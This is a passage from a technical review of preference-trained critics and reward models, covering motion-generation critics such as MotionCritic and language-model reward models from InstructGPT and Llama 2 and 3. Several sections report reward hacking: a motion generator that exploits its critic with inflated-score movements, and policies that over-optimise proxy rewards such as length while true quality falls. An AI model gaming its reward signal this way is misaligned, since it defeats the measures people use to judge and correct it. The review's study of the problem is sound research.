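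Combining these shares with the overall accuracy gives the critic's accuracy on near-ties and on the remaining pairs. The critic got roughly 59% right among pairs it scored less than 0.73 apart, which make up about 13% of the test set, and about 89% right among the rest. The 59% is almost exactly what the Bradley-Terry formula predicts for gaps that small, so the critic's low confidence on those pairs matched its accuracy. On the remaining pairs, it made some mistakes with high confidence. In the worst one, it scored the rejected clip 11.7 points higher, which under the formula corresponds to odds of more than 100,000 to 1 against the annotator's choice.

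Most of the critic's errors occur where its scores nearly tie. The team finds this reassuring, but any well-behaved critic would show the same pattern. The hypothesis is about pairs that people find close, but the paper doesn't report accuracy for those separately, and the 85% figure is an average over many obvious choices and some hard ones. The team could have calculated accuracy on close pairs from the 312 questions with ten answers each, where a split vote marks a close call.

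### A disputed result on the second generator

The FLAME test is the main evidence that the critic works on generators it wasn't trained on. FLAME was trained on different recordings and covers different actions, and a different annotator judged its clips. The task also differs somewhat, because the annotator picked the worst of four clips. A critic can succeed at this by detecting one obvious failure, even if it can't tell which of the other three clips is best.

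Zhao and colleagues report a lower accuracy for the same critic on the same set, 67.7% instead of 81.4%. On 603 pairs, that is 408 correct verdicts instead of 491, a difference too large to be due to chance. Their figure for MDM, 85.07%, is identical to the original. They don't explain the discrepancy, although the two papers share an author, Wentao Zhu.

If the lower figure is right, MotionCritic does slightly worse on FLAME than the person-ground rule, and a critic trained on one generator's clips loses most of its advantage on another's. Wang and colleagues have published the trained critic, so other researchers could check which figure is right. Until someone does, the FLAME result is weak support for the claim that the critic generalises.

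### Recordings ranked against recordings

HumanAct12's test set contains 1,190 recorded clips. Wang and colleagues scored them all and divided them by score into five equal groups. Five student volunteers, none of them from the original ten annotators, then compared pairs of clips from different groups without seeing the scores. The team used their choices to compute an Elo rating for each group, as in chess.

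The ratings followed the critic's scores but not FID, a standard measure that compares the overall statistics of a set of clips with those of real recordings. The lowest-scoring group contained faulty recordings, so the critic had found errors in data that researchers use as ground truth.

This is good evidence that a critic can learn something about real movement without training on any, but it is coarse. With 238 clips in each group, a critic could put the groups in the right order and still misjudge many pairs within them. The faults in the lowest group may also resemble those in MDM's worst clips, since MDM learned from HumanAct12.

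The second test used AMASS, a large archive of motion capture. The team added random noise of varying strength to the joint rotations in 6,346 recordings and checked whether the critic scored the originals higher. It generally did, and it was most accurate on clips of 60 frames, the length it had trained on. But noise makes a body jitter, and jitter is one of the faults the annotators were told to reject, so the critic had already been trained on many examples of it. The test didn't compare two clean recordings, or a clean recording with a smooth generated clip.

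### Recordings ranked against generated clips

How a critic scores a real item against a synthetic one depends on how much weight it gives to whether an item is real or synthetic. Training on pairs from the same model doesn't determine that weight. Two of the team's results are relevant to this.

AMASS recordings averaged a score of −1.10 and MDM's clips −2.08, which the team takes to mean that ordinary AMASS recordings are better than generated ones. But the gap is small given how widely scores vary within each source (standard deviations of 4.1 and 4.7). If both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped, a random AMASS recording would outscore a random MDM clip only about 56% of the time. No one asked people to compare the two, so we can't tell whether 56% is about right or the critic underrates motion capture. Most of the lowest-scoring AMASS recordings show people interacting with objects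 that the data leaves out, so a person sitting on a chair appears to defy gravity. A viewer who saw only the moving body might well agree with the low scores, even though the recordings aren't faulty.

The team also matched 120 recordings from HumanAct12 with 120 clips from MDM, ten pairs for each action, and asked people which one in each pair was better.

| Verdict | People | MotionCritic |
|---|---|---|
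| Generated clip better | 62.5% (75 pairs) | 74.2% (89 pairs) |
| Recorded clip better | 15.8% (19 pairs) | 25.8% (31 pairs) |
| About the same | 21.7% (26 pairs) | not an option |

The critic's choices differed from people's in 15 pairs (12.5%). Wang and colleagues present this as further proof that the critic matches human judgement. But always choosing the generated clip would have differed from people's choices in only 19 pairs, and the critic's four-pair advantage over that rule is too small to show much.

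The breakdown by action is slightly more encouraging. For one action, people preferred the recording in four pairs and the generated clip in one, and the critic matched their choice in all five. For another, people preferred the generated clip in nine of ten pairs, while the critic chose the recording in four. The critic wrongly favored the recording in some pairs and the generated clip in others, and nothing in the table suggests that it underrates every recording.

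HumanAct12 and MDM have almost the same average score, −2.22 and −2.08, so MDM should win about 51% of pairs, but the critic favoured it in 74%. The 120 generated clips may have been better than MDM's usual output, or a few very poor clips may have pulled MDM's average down.

### What these results mean for the hypothesis

The hypothesis depends on recordings being much better than generated clips, but in HumanAct12, people preferred the generated clip in 80% of the 94 pairs on which they had a preference. If the team had added these recordings to the training set and labeled each one as better than the generated clip, about four in five of those labels would have been wrong. That would be a good reason to leave the recordings out, but it isn't the reason the team gave.

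The same recordings would have been useful if people had judged the pairs. An 80:20 split is far from unanimous, and in the two-weight example, 94 such pairs would be enough to estimate the source weight to within about 0.26 points. The team therefore already had the kind of comparisons that the training set lacked, but used them only as a test.

AMASS would have been a fairer test of the hypothesis, because its recordings are probably better than MDM's clips. A simple experiment would be to train the same network twice on equal numbers of judged pairs, once with AMASS recordings among the options and once without, and compare the two critics on close pairs of generated clips and on recordings. The paper doesn't include this experiment, and its good results on real data don't show whether training with recordings would have made the critic worse, as the team expected, or better at everything.

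### The critic as a training signal

Wang and colleagues also used MotionCritic to fine-tune MDM. Each round had two steps. First, MDM trained as usual on recordings, which had not been used to train the critic. Then it generated a clip from noise, jumping from a random late point in the process straight to the finished movement, and the team adjusted MDM's weights to raise the clip's score. A penalty discouraged large changes between rounds.

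After only 800 rounds of fine-tuning, or 0.23% of the steps in MDM's original training, the clips had less jitter, twisting and floating. Volunteers who compared clips from different stages rated the later ones higher.

Without a limit on the scores, MDM also learned to exploit the critic by producing a few particular movements with inflated scores, which raised the average score while overall quality fell. The team therefore stopped rewarding clips that scored above 12, a limit they chose by experiment and roughly the highest score of any HumanAct12 recording. Some AMASS recordings score as high as 20.8, so a score above 12 can come from either an excellent movement or an exploit, and the critic alone can't separate the two. This weakness is to be expected at the top of the scale, where a critic trained on MDM's clips had few examples to learn from.

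Two standard measures, FID and accuracy, also worsened after 700 rounds. Accuracy is how often a classifier recognises the action the prompt asked for. The team discounts FID because it tracks human preference poorly, and their own test on recordings supports that. The fall in accuracy is harder to dismiss. Neither the annotators nor the critic saw the prompts, so a smooth movement of the wrong kind can earn a high score. Including recordings among the options wouldn't fix that unless the annotators also saw the prompts.

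The critic's scores also do not change smoothly. When the team added noise to AMASS recordings, the scores changed sharply near natural movement. The team regards this as partly desirable, because people also notice slight flaws. But a generator adjusted in small steps to raise the score can easily get stuck or move in the wrong direction.

### Later critics that keep to generated clips

Most later work on motion still compares a generator's own outputs. *AToM* (2025) samples several movements per prompt from one generator and uses GPT-4Vision, a model that can interpret images, to judge them in place of people. *HY-Motion 1.0* (2025) applies DPO to human preferences between its own model's samples, then trains further with a reward that penalises sliding feet and a drifting body. *HumanTracker* (2026) compares robots' attempts to follow the same reference movement, but the reference is not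 one of the movements being compared. None of these systems was designed to test whether recordings would have helped.

*ViT-H* (2026), which trains a motion generator for humanoid robots, favors preference pairs with a large reward gap over close pairs. It builds the pairs from automatic rewards, discards those whose gap is below a minimum, and selects the pair with the largest weighted gap from the rest. The larger gap makes the label more reliable and the distinction easier. However, the pairs train a generator directly, and fine distinctions may matter less for a generator than for a critic.

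Zhao and colleagues added physical labels to MotionPercept, arguing that human preferences reveal little about whether a body could really make a given movement. For each generated clip, they used a physics simulator to find the nearest movement that obeys physical laws and recorded how far the clip had to change. On MDM's clips, MotionCritic's scores had a correlation of only 0.33 with this measure, compared with 0.44 for a simple rule about foot contact. A new critic trained on both the human choices and the physical labels reached 0.73.

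The new critic agreed with people about as often as the old one, at 85.2% against 85.1% on MDM and 68.8% against 67.7% on FLAME. It therefore learned something from the physical labels that the human comparisons had left out, without agreeing less often with annotators. It needed no recordings to do this, which suggests that part of what references might supply, such as information about the laws of physics, can come from other sources.

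### Later critics that learn from recordings

In *MotionRFT*, Tan, Weng and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the hypothesis. They trained an encoder, a network that turns movements into compact descriptions, to match recorded movements with their captions. They then froze the encoder and trained a small added module on the MotionPercept pairs. The critic had therefore learned from recordings, although its preference pairs contained only generated clips. It agreed with the annotators on 86.1% of test pairs, compared with 85.1% for a retrained MotionCritic. It led by 1.3 points with each of two other ways of representing the body.

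Learning from recordings didn't harm the critic's ability to tell generated clips apart. The experiment can't show that recordings caused the gain, because the two critics also differ in their networks and training. It also doesn't address the original worry, since none of the comparisons included a recording. But it offers a practical compromise, in which the network learns what movement looks like from recordings and what people prefer from pairs of clips generated by the same model.

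Tan, Weng and colleagues used a second module to classify clips as real or generated. It was right 91.8% of the time, but the other published scores imply that it let roughly half of the generated clips pass as real. This assumes that those scores treat "real" as the positive class, as the training labels do. On the same assumption, about 85% of the test clips were real, so a classifier that always answered "real" would have been right 85% of the time. With a second body representation, the module was right 93.9% of the time and let through about two in five generated clips. The imbalance may have biased it towards answering "real", and a stricter threshold would catch more generated clips. Even so, a network trained specifically to detect origin often failed, which makes it less obvious that recordings would be easy to recognise in every comparison.

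The same system uses recordings in a third way, to judge whether a movement fits its caption. The method first appeared in *EasyTune* (2026), an earlier paper from the same project. For each caption, the critic retrieves the recordings it scores as the best matches. If the correct recording is not among them, it becomes the winner of a new pair, and the highest-scoring wrong recording becomes the loser. Both are real recordings, so the critic can't use their source to tell them apart. The pair is also hard by design, because the critic has just ranked the two in the wrong order. The comparison is therefore difficult even though the designer always declares a reference the winner, which shows that the difficulty depends on what the reference is compared with. These pairs train a critic to judge meaning rather than naturalness, but the same approach could work for naturalness if people ranked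 recordings of varying quality.

*MotionRFT* relies more on recordings than on preferences to train generators. Its combined reward gives a weight of 1 each to matching the caption and resembling the corresponding recording, and 0.002 each to human preference and looking real.

### A critic trained on people and robots together

In *Towards Motion Turing Test*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) did show annotators real human movement, alongside robot movement. They gathered 500 five-second clips of people and 500 of humanoid robots, some of them simulated. To hide metal shells and exposed joints, they converted every clip to the same featureless body model. Thirty annotators rated how human each movement looked on a scale from 0 to 5, and the team kept the ratings of the 25 who were consistent with one another. The results apply only indirectly to MotionPercept, because annotators rated clips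 instead of comparing them and the machine movement came from robots instead of a generator.

Annotators rated people's movement much higher than real robots'. For jumping, the average ratings were 4.43 for people and 1.20 for robots. Even for dancing, where the gap was one of the smallest, the averages were 3.47 and 2.26. Scores from a network trained on the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the annotators' scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that was given rendered videos, reached at most 0.23.

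A correlation of 0.68 is less informative than it looks, because a detector that only told people from robots would have reached 0.87 if every person had outscored every robot. *I-Robot* presents such a detector, a network that uses poses alone, to expose false alibis in surveillance footage. Separate correlations for the human clips and the robot clips would show whether Li and colleagues' critic makes fine distinctions, but they don't report them.

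Two smaller results suggest that the network had learned more than whether a clip showed a person or a robot. The team had asked some volunteers to move like robots, and annotators gave these clips scores that overlapped with those of real robots. The network's scores followed the same pattern. It also gave the XPeng IRON, a robot missing from its training data, a score of 4.25, close to the annotators' average of 4.36 and well above the usual range for robots. A critic that had learned only to recognise robots would have given the IRON a lower score. This is only one robot, but the result fits the view that references do less harm when people judge them the same way they judge everything else.

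## Language models: reward models trained on feedback about model outputs

InstructGPT, which MotionCritic's developers cited as a precedent, left references out of its comparisons, but not for the reason they gave. The papers on four influential language-model pipelines, two from OpenAI and two from Meta, justify their choice of comparisons by speed, variety, and the need for a critic that is accurate on the generator's latest outputs. None of them gives the developers' reason, that human-written answers would be too easy to recognise. The earliest pipeline included human references in nearly half of its comparisons, and the latest ranked edited answers above the model's own.

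### OpenAI's summaries, with references among the options

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each post came with a reference summary written by its author. Labellers read a post and chose the better of two summaries. These summaries included the references and outputs from the current generator, earlier generators and various baselines.

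The published list of sources adds up to 64,709 pairs for the final reward models. Of these, 28,242 (44%) include a reference, 26,831 (41%) are two samples from one model, and 9,636 (15%) are samples from two different models. Stiennon and colleagues say that they had no systematic plan for the mix and chose what seemed best at the time. They did include some comparisons between references and a supervised model's summaries in most batches, so that a change in how often labellers preferred the reference would reveal a shift in their standards.

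Labellers often preferred model summaries to the human-written references. They chose the reference 57% of the time against a supervised model (one trained only to imitate references) and 39% of the time against the smallest feedback-trained model, which was a tenth the size. A critic that always picked the human summary would have done badly, so training pushed the critic to assess quality and to weigh a summary's source correctly.

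The critic doesn't seem to have overrated human writing. In one test, the 6.7-billion-parameter version chose between a human-written reference summary and three random sentences copied from the post, and preferred the reference only 59.5% of the time. The critic's bias towards longer summaries may have favoured the copied sentences. On news articles, which it had never trained on, it agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another (66.9%).

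### How the summary critic handled small edits

To test how well the critic made fine distinctions, Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with as few changes as possible. Other labellers then compared each edited summary with the original without knowing which was which. They preferred the edited version 85.6% of the time, and the larger critic scored it higher 83.7% of the time. These figures come from the paper's appendix, and the main text gives slightly lower ones. When the team swapped the roles of people in a summary, so that it attributed actions to the wrong person, the critic scored the original higher about 97% of the time.

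The critic was less reliable when an improvement made the summary shorter. It scored the improved version higher 66.0% of the time, while people preferred it 76.2% of the time. When the improvement made the summary longer, the rates were almost equal, at 89.2% for the critic and 88.6% for people. A smaller critic, with 1.3 billion parameters, had also learned to favor summaries that ask for advice, because many Reddit posts do. On a forum for embarrassing stories, where such a question is out of place, it scored the reference summary higher with "What should I do?" added at the end about two-thirds of the time. The larger critic did so a quarter of the time.

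The critic detected small edits nearly as well as people did, even though references appeared in 44% of its training pairs. This is evidence that references don't necessarily make a critic less sensitive to such edits. But the team didn't train a critic without references, which might have done better still.

The same paper shows how a critic's accuracy changes as the generator improves. In each row below, both summaries come from the same model.

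| Source of both summaries | Two labellers agree | Critic and labeller agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised model | 68.6% | 70.8% |
| 6.7B supervised model | 70.8% | 69.7% |
| 6.7B model trained with the critic | 60.4% | 62.3% |

Agreement with the critic fell by about 7 points after the generator trained against it. Agreement between labellers seems to have fallen too, though the estimate in the last row has a standard error of nearly 6 points. So part of the drop in agreement with the critic probably came from outputs that were harder to choose between, rather than from a worse critic.

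### InstructGPT and the ranking of several outputs

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows written instructions. Labellers first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The team then trained the critic on labellers' rankings of model outputs for 33,000 prompts. Most of these outputs came from the models trained on the example answers, and some came from models that had already been through reinforcement learning.

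Labellers ranked between four and nine outputs at a time, which the paper says was to speed up the collection of comparisons. A ranking of four contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one data set, the critic overfitted within a single pass because each output appeared in up to eight pairs. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

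The critic predicted its own labellers' choices 72.4% of the time and those of a held-out group 69.6% of the time. Labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% of pairs. At that level of agreement, a critic that always predicted the majority choice could match an individual labeller at most about 84% of the time, so there was still room for improvement. The paper doesn't break accuracy down by how close the outputs were or discuss whether human answers would have made the comparisons too easy.

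After training the critic, the team shifted its scores so that the labellers' written answers averaged zero. If the critic misjudged human writing, this zero point was wrong. That does no harm in reinforcement learning, but it would mislead anyone who read a positive score as "better than a person".

### Llama 2 and the weekly batches

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes a much larger effort, with 1.4 million comparisons collected in 14 weekly batches. Labellers wrote a prompt, read two answers, chose one, and said whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. To make the answers more diverse, the two came from different but closely related variants of the model, with different amounts of randomness, so they were not strictly same-model pairs.

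Of the four papers, Meta's comes closest to making an argument about discrimination when it explains why it collected comparisons weekly. As the chat model improved, its answers changed, and a critic that hadn't seen the new kind of answer could quickly lose accuracy. Meta therefore started each round of training by collecting new comparisons of the latest models' answers. This is a reason to include recent outputs, but not to exclude other data.

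Meta started with public data sets, including comparisons of posts from online forums, because its own labels were not ready yet. It later found no sign that these data hurt the critic, and it kept them alongside its own labels, hoping they would help the critic generalise and make it harder for the chat model to exploit. The finished helpfulness critic picked the preferred item in 80.0% of pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, which consists of Reddit comments, and in 63.2% of pairs from Meta's own labellers. Because the training mix included public data, this doesn't test the critic on an unfamiliar source, but it does show that one critic can handle both human and model text.

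Meta spent its money on comparisons instead of more written answers because written answers were expensive and its supervised model could already match them. The team examined 180 examples by hand and found that the model's answers were often as good as those its annotators had written. If that was typical, human answers would not have easily beaten the model's in a comparison.

### Accuracy by strength of preference

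Labellers rated how much better the winner was, so *Llama 2* can report accuracy separately for close and distant pairs. The first two columns show the accuracy of the final helpfulness and safety critics, each on its own kind of data. The last two come from an experiment on the helpfulness critic's loss.

| Winner was | Helpfulness critic | Safety critic | No margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
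| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% | 79.1% | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% | 66.9% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% | 54.5% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% | 62.5% | 62.9% |

The critics were barely better than chance on the closest pairs. They may not have missed real differences, because the labellers were also unsure about those pairs, and a second labeller might have disagreed with the first as often as the critics did. More surprisingly, when labellers thought one answer was significantly better (top row), the helpfulness critic still chose the other nearly one time in five. Training on outputs from closely related models did not ensure that a critic could reliably pick the better answer, even when the difference was obvious to a person.

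The averages also show that close calls were common. The helpfulness critic's overall score of 63.2% means that at most a third of the test pairs were in the top category. The share of near-ties rose sharply over the 14 batches, as better models gave labellers two good answers to choose between.

The margin in the last column changes the Bradley-Terry loss from −log σ(Δ) to

−log σ(Δ − m),

where Δ is the winner's lead and m depends on the labeller's rating. The large version sets m to 3 for "significantly better", then 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the critic already scores a significantly better answer 2 points higher. Without a margin the pair pushes the scores apart with a force of 0.12, and with a margin of 3 the force is 0.73. The margin thus stops easy pairs from losing their influence so soon.

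The larger margin had a small benefit, raising accuracy by 1.6 points on the most distinct pairs but lowering it by 0.2 on the closest. A smaller margin, capped at 1, raised accuracy by about half a point both on the closest pairs and overall. The margin also pushed scores towards two extremes, which could cause trouble in reinforcement learning. Meta accepted the trade-off because it considered accuracy on distinct answers the most important for improving the chat model. This priority is nearly the opposite of the concern about fine distinctions, though *Llama 2* offers no experiment to support it.

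### Llama 3 and the edited answers

For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta again showed labellers answers from two different models, but this time it deliberately trained the models differently, so that one might be stronger at code, for example. It then discarded every pair whose winner was only slightly or marginally better. It also dropped the margin term from the critic's loss, because the gains had shrunk as the data grew. Meta ran six rounds, collecting new comparisons from the latest models in each. It trained the critic on all the comparisons so far, and trained the generator with DPO, mainly on the most recent ones.

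Discarding close pairs makes some sense because they carry little information and are easily decided by labellers' tastes. But a good generator's samples are usually close, so the critic gets no direct training on the comparisons it will make most often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports no comparison of critics trained with and without the discarded pairs.

For some prompts, Meta added a third answer by having the labeller improve the chosen one, either by rewriting it or by telling the model what to change. The critic then trained on a ranking that put the edited answer first, the chosen answer second and the rejected answer last. An edited answer is partly a reference, but most of its text still comes from the generator, so it gives the critic a weaker cue about its source than an answer written from scratch.

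In the summarisation study, people preferred the edited version 85.6% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.8 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. As a rough estimate, this puts such pairs close to the most informative range, so two items can evidently share most of their words and still make an excellent training pair.

The same study also suggests a danger in always counting the edit as the winner. At that rate, about one label in seven would be wrong, and any habit of the editors would predict the label perfectly. The published averages imply that about three-quarters of the edits to summaries made them longer. A critic trained on edits like those would learn to reward length. A second labeller could judge each edited answer without knowing which answer had been edited, as in the summarisation study, but Meta doesn't report doing this.

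### How scores rise while quality falls

Meta's worry about outdated critics has a well-studied cause, known as over-optimisation. Suppose that a generator's answers run from 50 to 200 words, and that the longer ones are usually more complete. Labellers tend to choose them, so the critic learns to reward length. Reinforcement learning then makes longer answers more likely, and at first readers are happier. Eventually the generator writes 800-word answers. The critic was not trained on comparisons between complete answers and bloated ones, so its scores keep rising even though readers now find the answers worse.

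Length is only one example of a feature the critic overrates. As the generator concentrates on such features, its outputs look less and less like the critic's training pairs.

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of generators to follow one critic more and more closely, then asked human labellers to compare the results with the reference summaries. Light training improved the summaries. Stronger training made them worse even though the critic predicted further gains, and eventually the critic's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. The reference summaries were useful as a fixed standard for comparing the generators.

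Measuring overoptimization precisely takes more labels than people can supply, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model from InstructGPT instead of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of outputs from one generator. They then trained smaller critics on those labels and optimised the generator against these critics while tracking the gold score.

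They measured how far the generator had moved by d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its current and original outputs. With the starting gold score set to zero, two simple formulas fitted the results:

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the critic. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The team fitted the best-of-n formula on data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

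Gao and colleagues think the two constants, α and β, reflect different faults. A critic with random errors scores some outputs too high by chance, so selecting by score raises quality more slowly than the score but never lowers it. This gap affects α. They attribute the decline in quality, and most of β, to outputs outside the critic's training distribution. Larger critics had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, but critics trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing. Using four times as many comparisons helped considerably, while training four times on the same ones was no better than training once. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of data size.

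The usual penalty for moving away from the starting point did little in these experiments. It stopped the generator earlier on the same curve but did not improve quality at a given distance, although the team warns that this may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality, as measured by GPT-4's preferences, with DPO and similar methods that train without a separate critic. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted those results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

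### Fresh comparisons

The obvious remedy is the one Meta used, which is to stop every so often, collect comparisons of the current outputs and train the critic again. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. Suppose the generator travels a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new critic for each. Every round then covers d/k, and the gains add up to

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

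The extra term, βd log k, is the gain from retraining. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds about 0.69βd. Retraining does not reduce the losses from random error, since α is unchanged.

This calculation assumes that every new critic is as good as the first, and implies that ten rounds, each run to its peak, would bring ten times the improvement of one. The team says that the calculation can hold only up to some number of rounds, and the other papers suggest why. As Llama 2 improved, more of its pairs became near-ties, and labellers of the improved summaries seem to have agreed less often. Later critics therefore learn from harder choices and noisier labels. Fresh pairs solve the problem of unfamiliar outputs but provide less information per label, so well-chosen edits or answers from other sources could be most useful in later rounds.

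### West-of-N and self-labelled pairs

New human comparisons cost money, so Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) used a critic to label new pairs in *West-of-N*. They first trained a base critic on half of the available human comparisons. For each new prompt, the current generator produced 64 answers, and the base critic compared them in a knockout tournament to find the best and the worst. These two answers became a new training pair, with the best labelled as preferred. The researchers then trained a second critic on equal numbers of human-labelled and critic-labelled pairs.

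Taking the extremes makes the labels more reliable. With only two answers per prompt, the base critic had to label every pair, including the close ones, and its mistakes made the second critic worse than the first. With 64 answers, the labels were mostly right. Pace and colleagues prove that if the base critic's predicted probabilities are never off by more than ε, then with enough samples the label is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε. For example, if the predictions are off by at most 10 percentage points, the label would be correct at least 80% of the time.

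The method raised accuracy on human comparisons by up to about 2.3 points. The paper contrasts this with the roughly 1 point that Stiennon and colleagues gained by doubling their human data. In direct tests, the self-labelled pairs helped about as much as the unused half of the human comparisons, or more. Gains were larger with better base critics. Models trained by reinforcement learning with the new critics also improved.

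West-of-N is relevant to the worry about easy comparisons. It trains the critic on the best and worst of 64 answers, which differ far more than two random samples do, and the critic still improved. The same generator wrote both answers in each pair. A large quality gap therefore seems harmless, and even helpful, when both answers come from the same source.

Pace and colleagues credit accurate labels and the fact that the pairs came from the generator that the critic would score. That generator was orders of magnitude more likely to produce the new answers than those in the human data. One of their three data sets was OpenAI's summarisation data, which they describe as pairs of model-written summaries. By the original count, 44% of those pairs include a human reference, so some of the off-policy text came from humans and not only from older models. Their experiments don't separate the effects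 of human text from those of older models' text, so they can't show which kind matters.

They also repeated the procedure after reinforcement learning, with new samples from the improved generator. The critic's accuracy on the original human comparisons fell back somewhat, but it became better at picking the best of 64 answers from the generator. The second round would have looked like a mistake if judged only by accuracy on the original comparisons.

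Unlike fresh human comparisons, self-labelling adds no new information about what people want, because the labels come from the base critic. If the base critic rewards length, the best of 64 answers will tend to be long and the worst short, and the second critic will learn the same preference from these pairs. Filtering by confidence improved the results further, but it wouldn't remove errors the base critic makes with high confidence.

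### Reweighting the old comparisons

It's also possible to adapt a critic without new labels or new samples. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) do this in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling*. They keep the original human comparisons but give more weight to those that resemble the generator's current outputs. For answers a and b to prompt x, the basic weight is

w = [π_now(a|x) · π_now(b|x)] / [π_old(a|x) · π_old(b|x)],

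where π_old is the model that wrote the answers and π_now is the generator as it stands. The critic's usual loss on each pair is multiplied by w. On average, the weighted loss on the old pairs equals the ordinary loss on pairs that the current generator would have produced.

If 10% of the old answers used bullet points and 40% of the new ones do, a pair in which both answers have them gets a weight of 4 × 4 = 16, and a pair in which neither does gets about 0.44. Training then emphasizes telling good bulleted answers from bad ones. Language models assign a probability to any text, so there's no need to estimate these ratios with a classifier, which fails when the two sources are very different.

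One method alternates between training the generator and reweighting the critic. In summarisation and chat experiments, it produced better generators than standard RLHF did with the same labels.

The weights vary more widely as the generator moves away from its starting point. If the current generator assigns each token of a 100-token answer a probability 5% higher than the old model did, the ratio for the whole answer is about 130, and for two such answers it is more than 17,000. A few pairs can then dominate the loss. Reweighting also can't make up for kinds of answers missing from the old data. If no labeller ever saw an 800-word answer, reweighting can't teach the critic that such an answer is too long.

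## Reasoning and chat: judges trained on the policy's answers or on stronger models' answers

A critic trained on another model's answers can become more accurate on those answers without getting any better at training the policy. Two research teams tested this, one with mathematics problems and one with medical questions, and both got a better policy from the critic trained on the policy's own answers than from the critic trained on a stronger model's. Neither team trained a critic on human writing. The stronger model's answers are the closest thing to reference data in these experiments, since they are good and the policy didn't write them.

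### One judge, three sources of answers

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) tried to improve Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on mathematics problems whose answers a simple program can't check. Their judge, the much larger Qwen3-32B, reads a problem and one answer, reasons in writing, and gives a score. It learns from answers marked right or wrong instead of from comparisons, so it isn't strictly preference-based.

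To train the judge, the team sampled 16 answers to each problem from Qwen3-1.7B and had GPT-OSS-120B label each one correct or incorrect. This gave 18,774 examples, half correct and half incorrect. The judge received a reward whenever its verdict matched that label.

The team trained two more judges in the same way, one on answers from a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the other on answers from a stronger one, Qwen3-8B. Each judge then supplied the rewards for training a fresh copy of Qwen3-1.7B on problems without answer keys. Only the source of the judge's training answers changed; the judge's starting weights, the recipe and the policy stayed the same. The table shows how the resulting policies did on five mathematics competitions, and its last column gives the average without HMMT 2024.

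| Judge that trained the policy | Five competitions | Without HMMT 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 35.2 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-32B with no training as a judge | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers | 41.1 | 44.6 |
| Trained on Qwen3-8B's answers | 40.4 | 44.6 |
| Trained on the policy's own answers | 43.4 | 45.9 |

All four judges improved the policy. But the two trained on other models' answers were slightly less useful than the untrained judge, even though each had become more accurate on held-out answers from the model it learned from.

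The benefit of training a judge on the policy's own answers is less certain. Most of this judge's lead over the untrained judge comes from HMMT 2024, where their policies scored 33.3% and 26.7%. Without that competition, the lead shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.3. The two HMMT scores also match 10 and 8 correct answers out of 30, so they may come from a single attempt at each problem instead of the usual average over 16. Without HMMT 2024, the lead over the two off-policy judges is still 1.3 points. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that training on another model's answers doesn't help than that training on the policy's own answers does.

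Llama's answers were the easiest to judge, the policy's own came next, and Qwen3-8B's were the hardest. Aggarwal and colleagues think the off-policy judges failed because they didn't generalise to the policy's answers. But the results could also be explained by moderately difficult examples teaching the judge most, since training on the policy's answers worked best and training on the easiest or hardest answers gave about the same result. The team made this comparison with only one policy. Repeating it with Qwen3-8B as the policy would separate these explanations, because the hardest answers would then be the on-policy ones.

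Training on the policy's answers also didn't help when the judge was too weak. When Qwen3-1.7B learned to judge its own answers, its accuracy barely changed, while the 32B judge gained about 10 points. The policy averaged 37.8 when the small judge was trained and 38.8 when it wasn't. This fits the finding from JudgeBench that a judge has particular trouble with the mistakes of the model it is built on.

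The team also showed the judge reference answers as an answer key. The judge never scores a reference used this way, so the reference can't act as a source cue. With the key and further training, the judge was right 92% of the time, about 10 points above the trained judge without a key. But the policy it trained averaged 43.2, compared with 43.4 without a key, so a large gain in a judge's accuracy may not improve the policy.

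### Reward models trained on Gemini's answers

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test with Bradley-Terry reward models, which do learn from comparisons. For each of 5,000 medical questions, they sampled two answers from the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, and two from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. GPT-4.1 picked the better answer in each pair. They trained one reward model on the policy's pairs, one on Gemini's and one on both, all starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and used each to train the policy.

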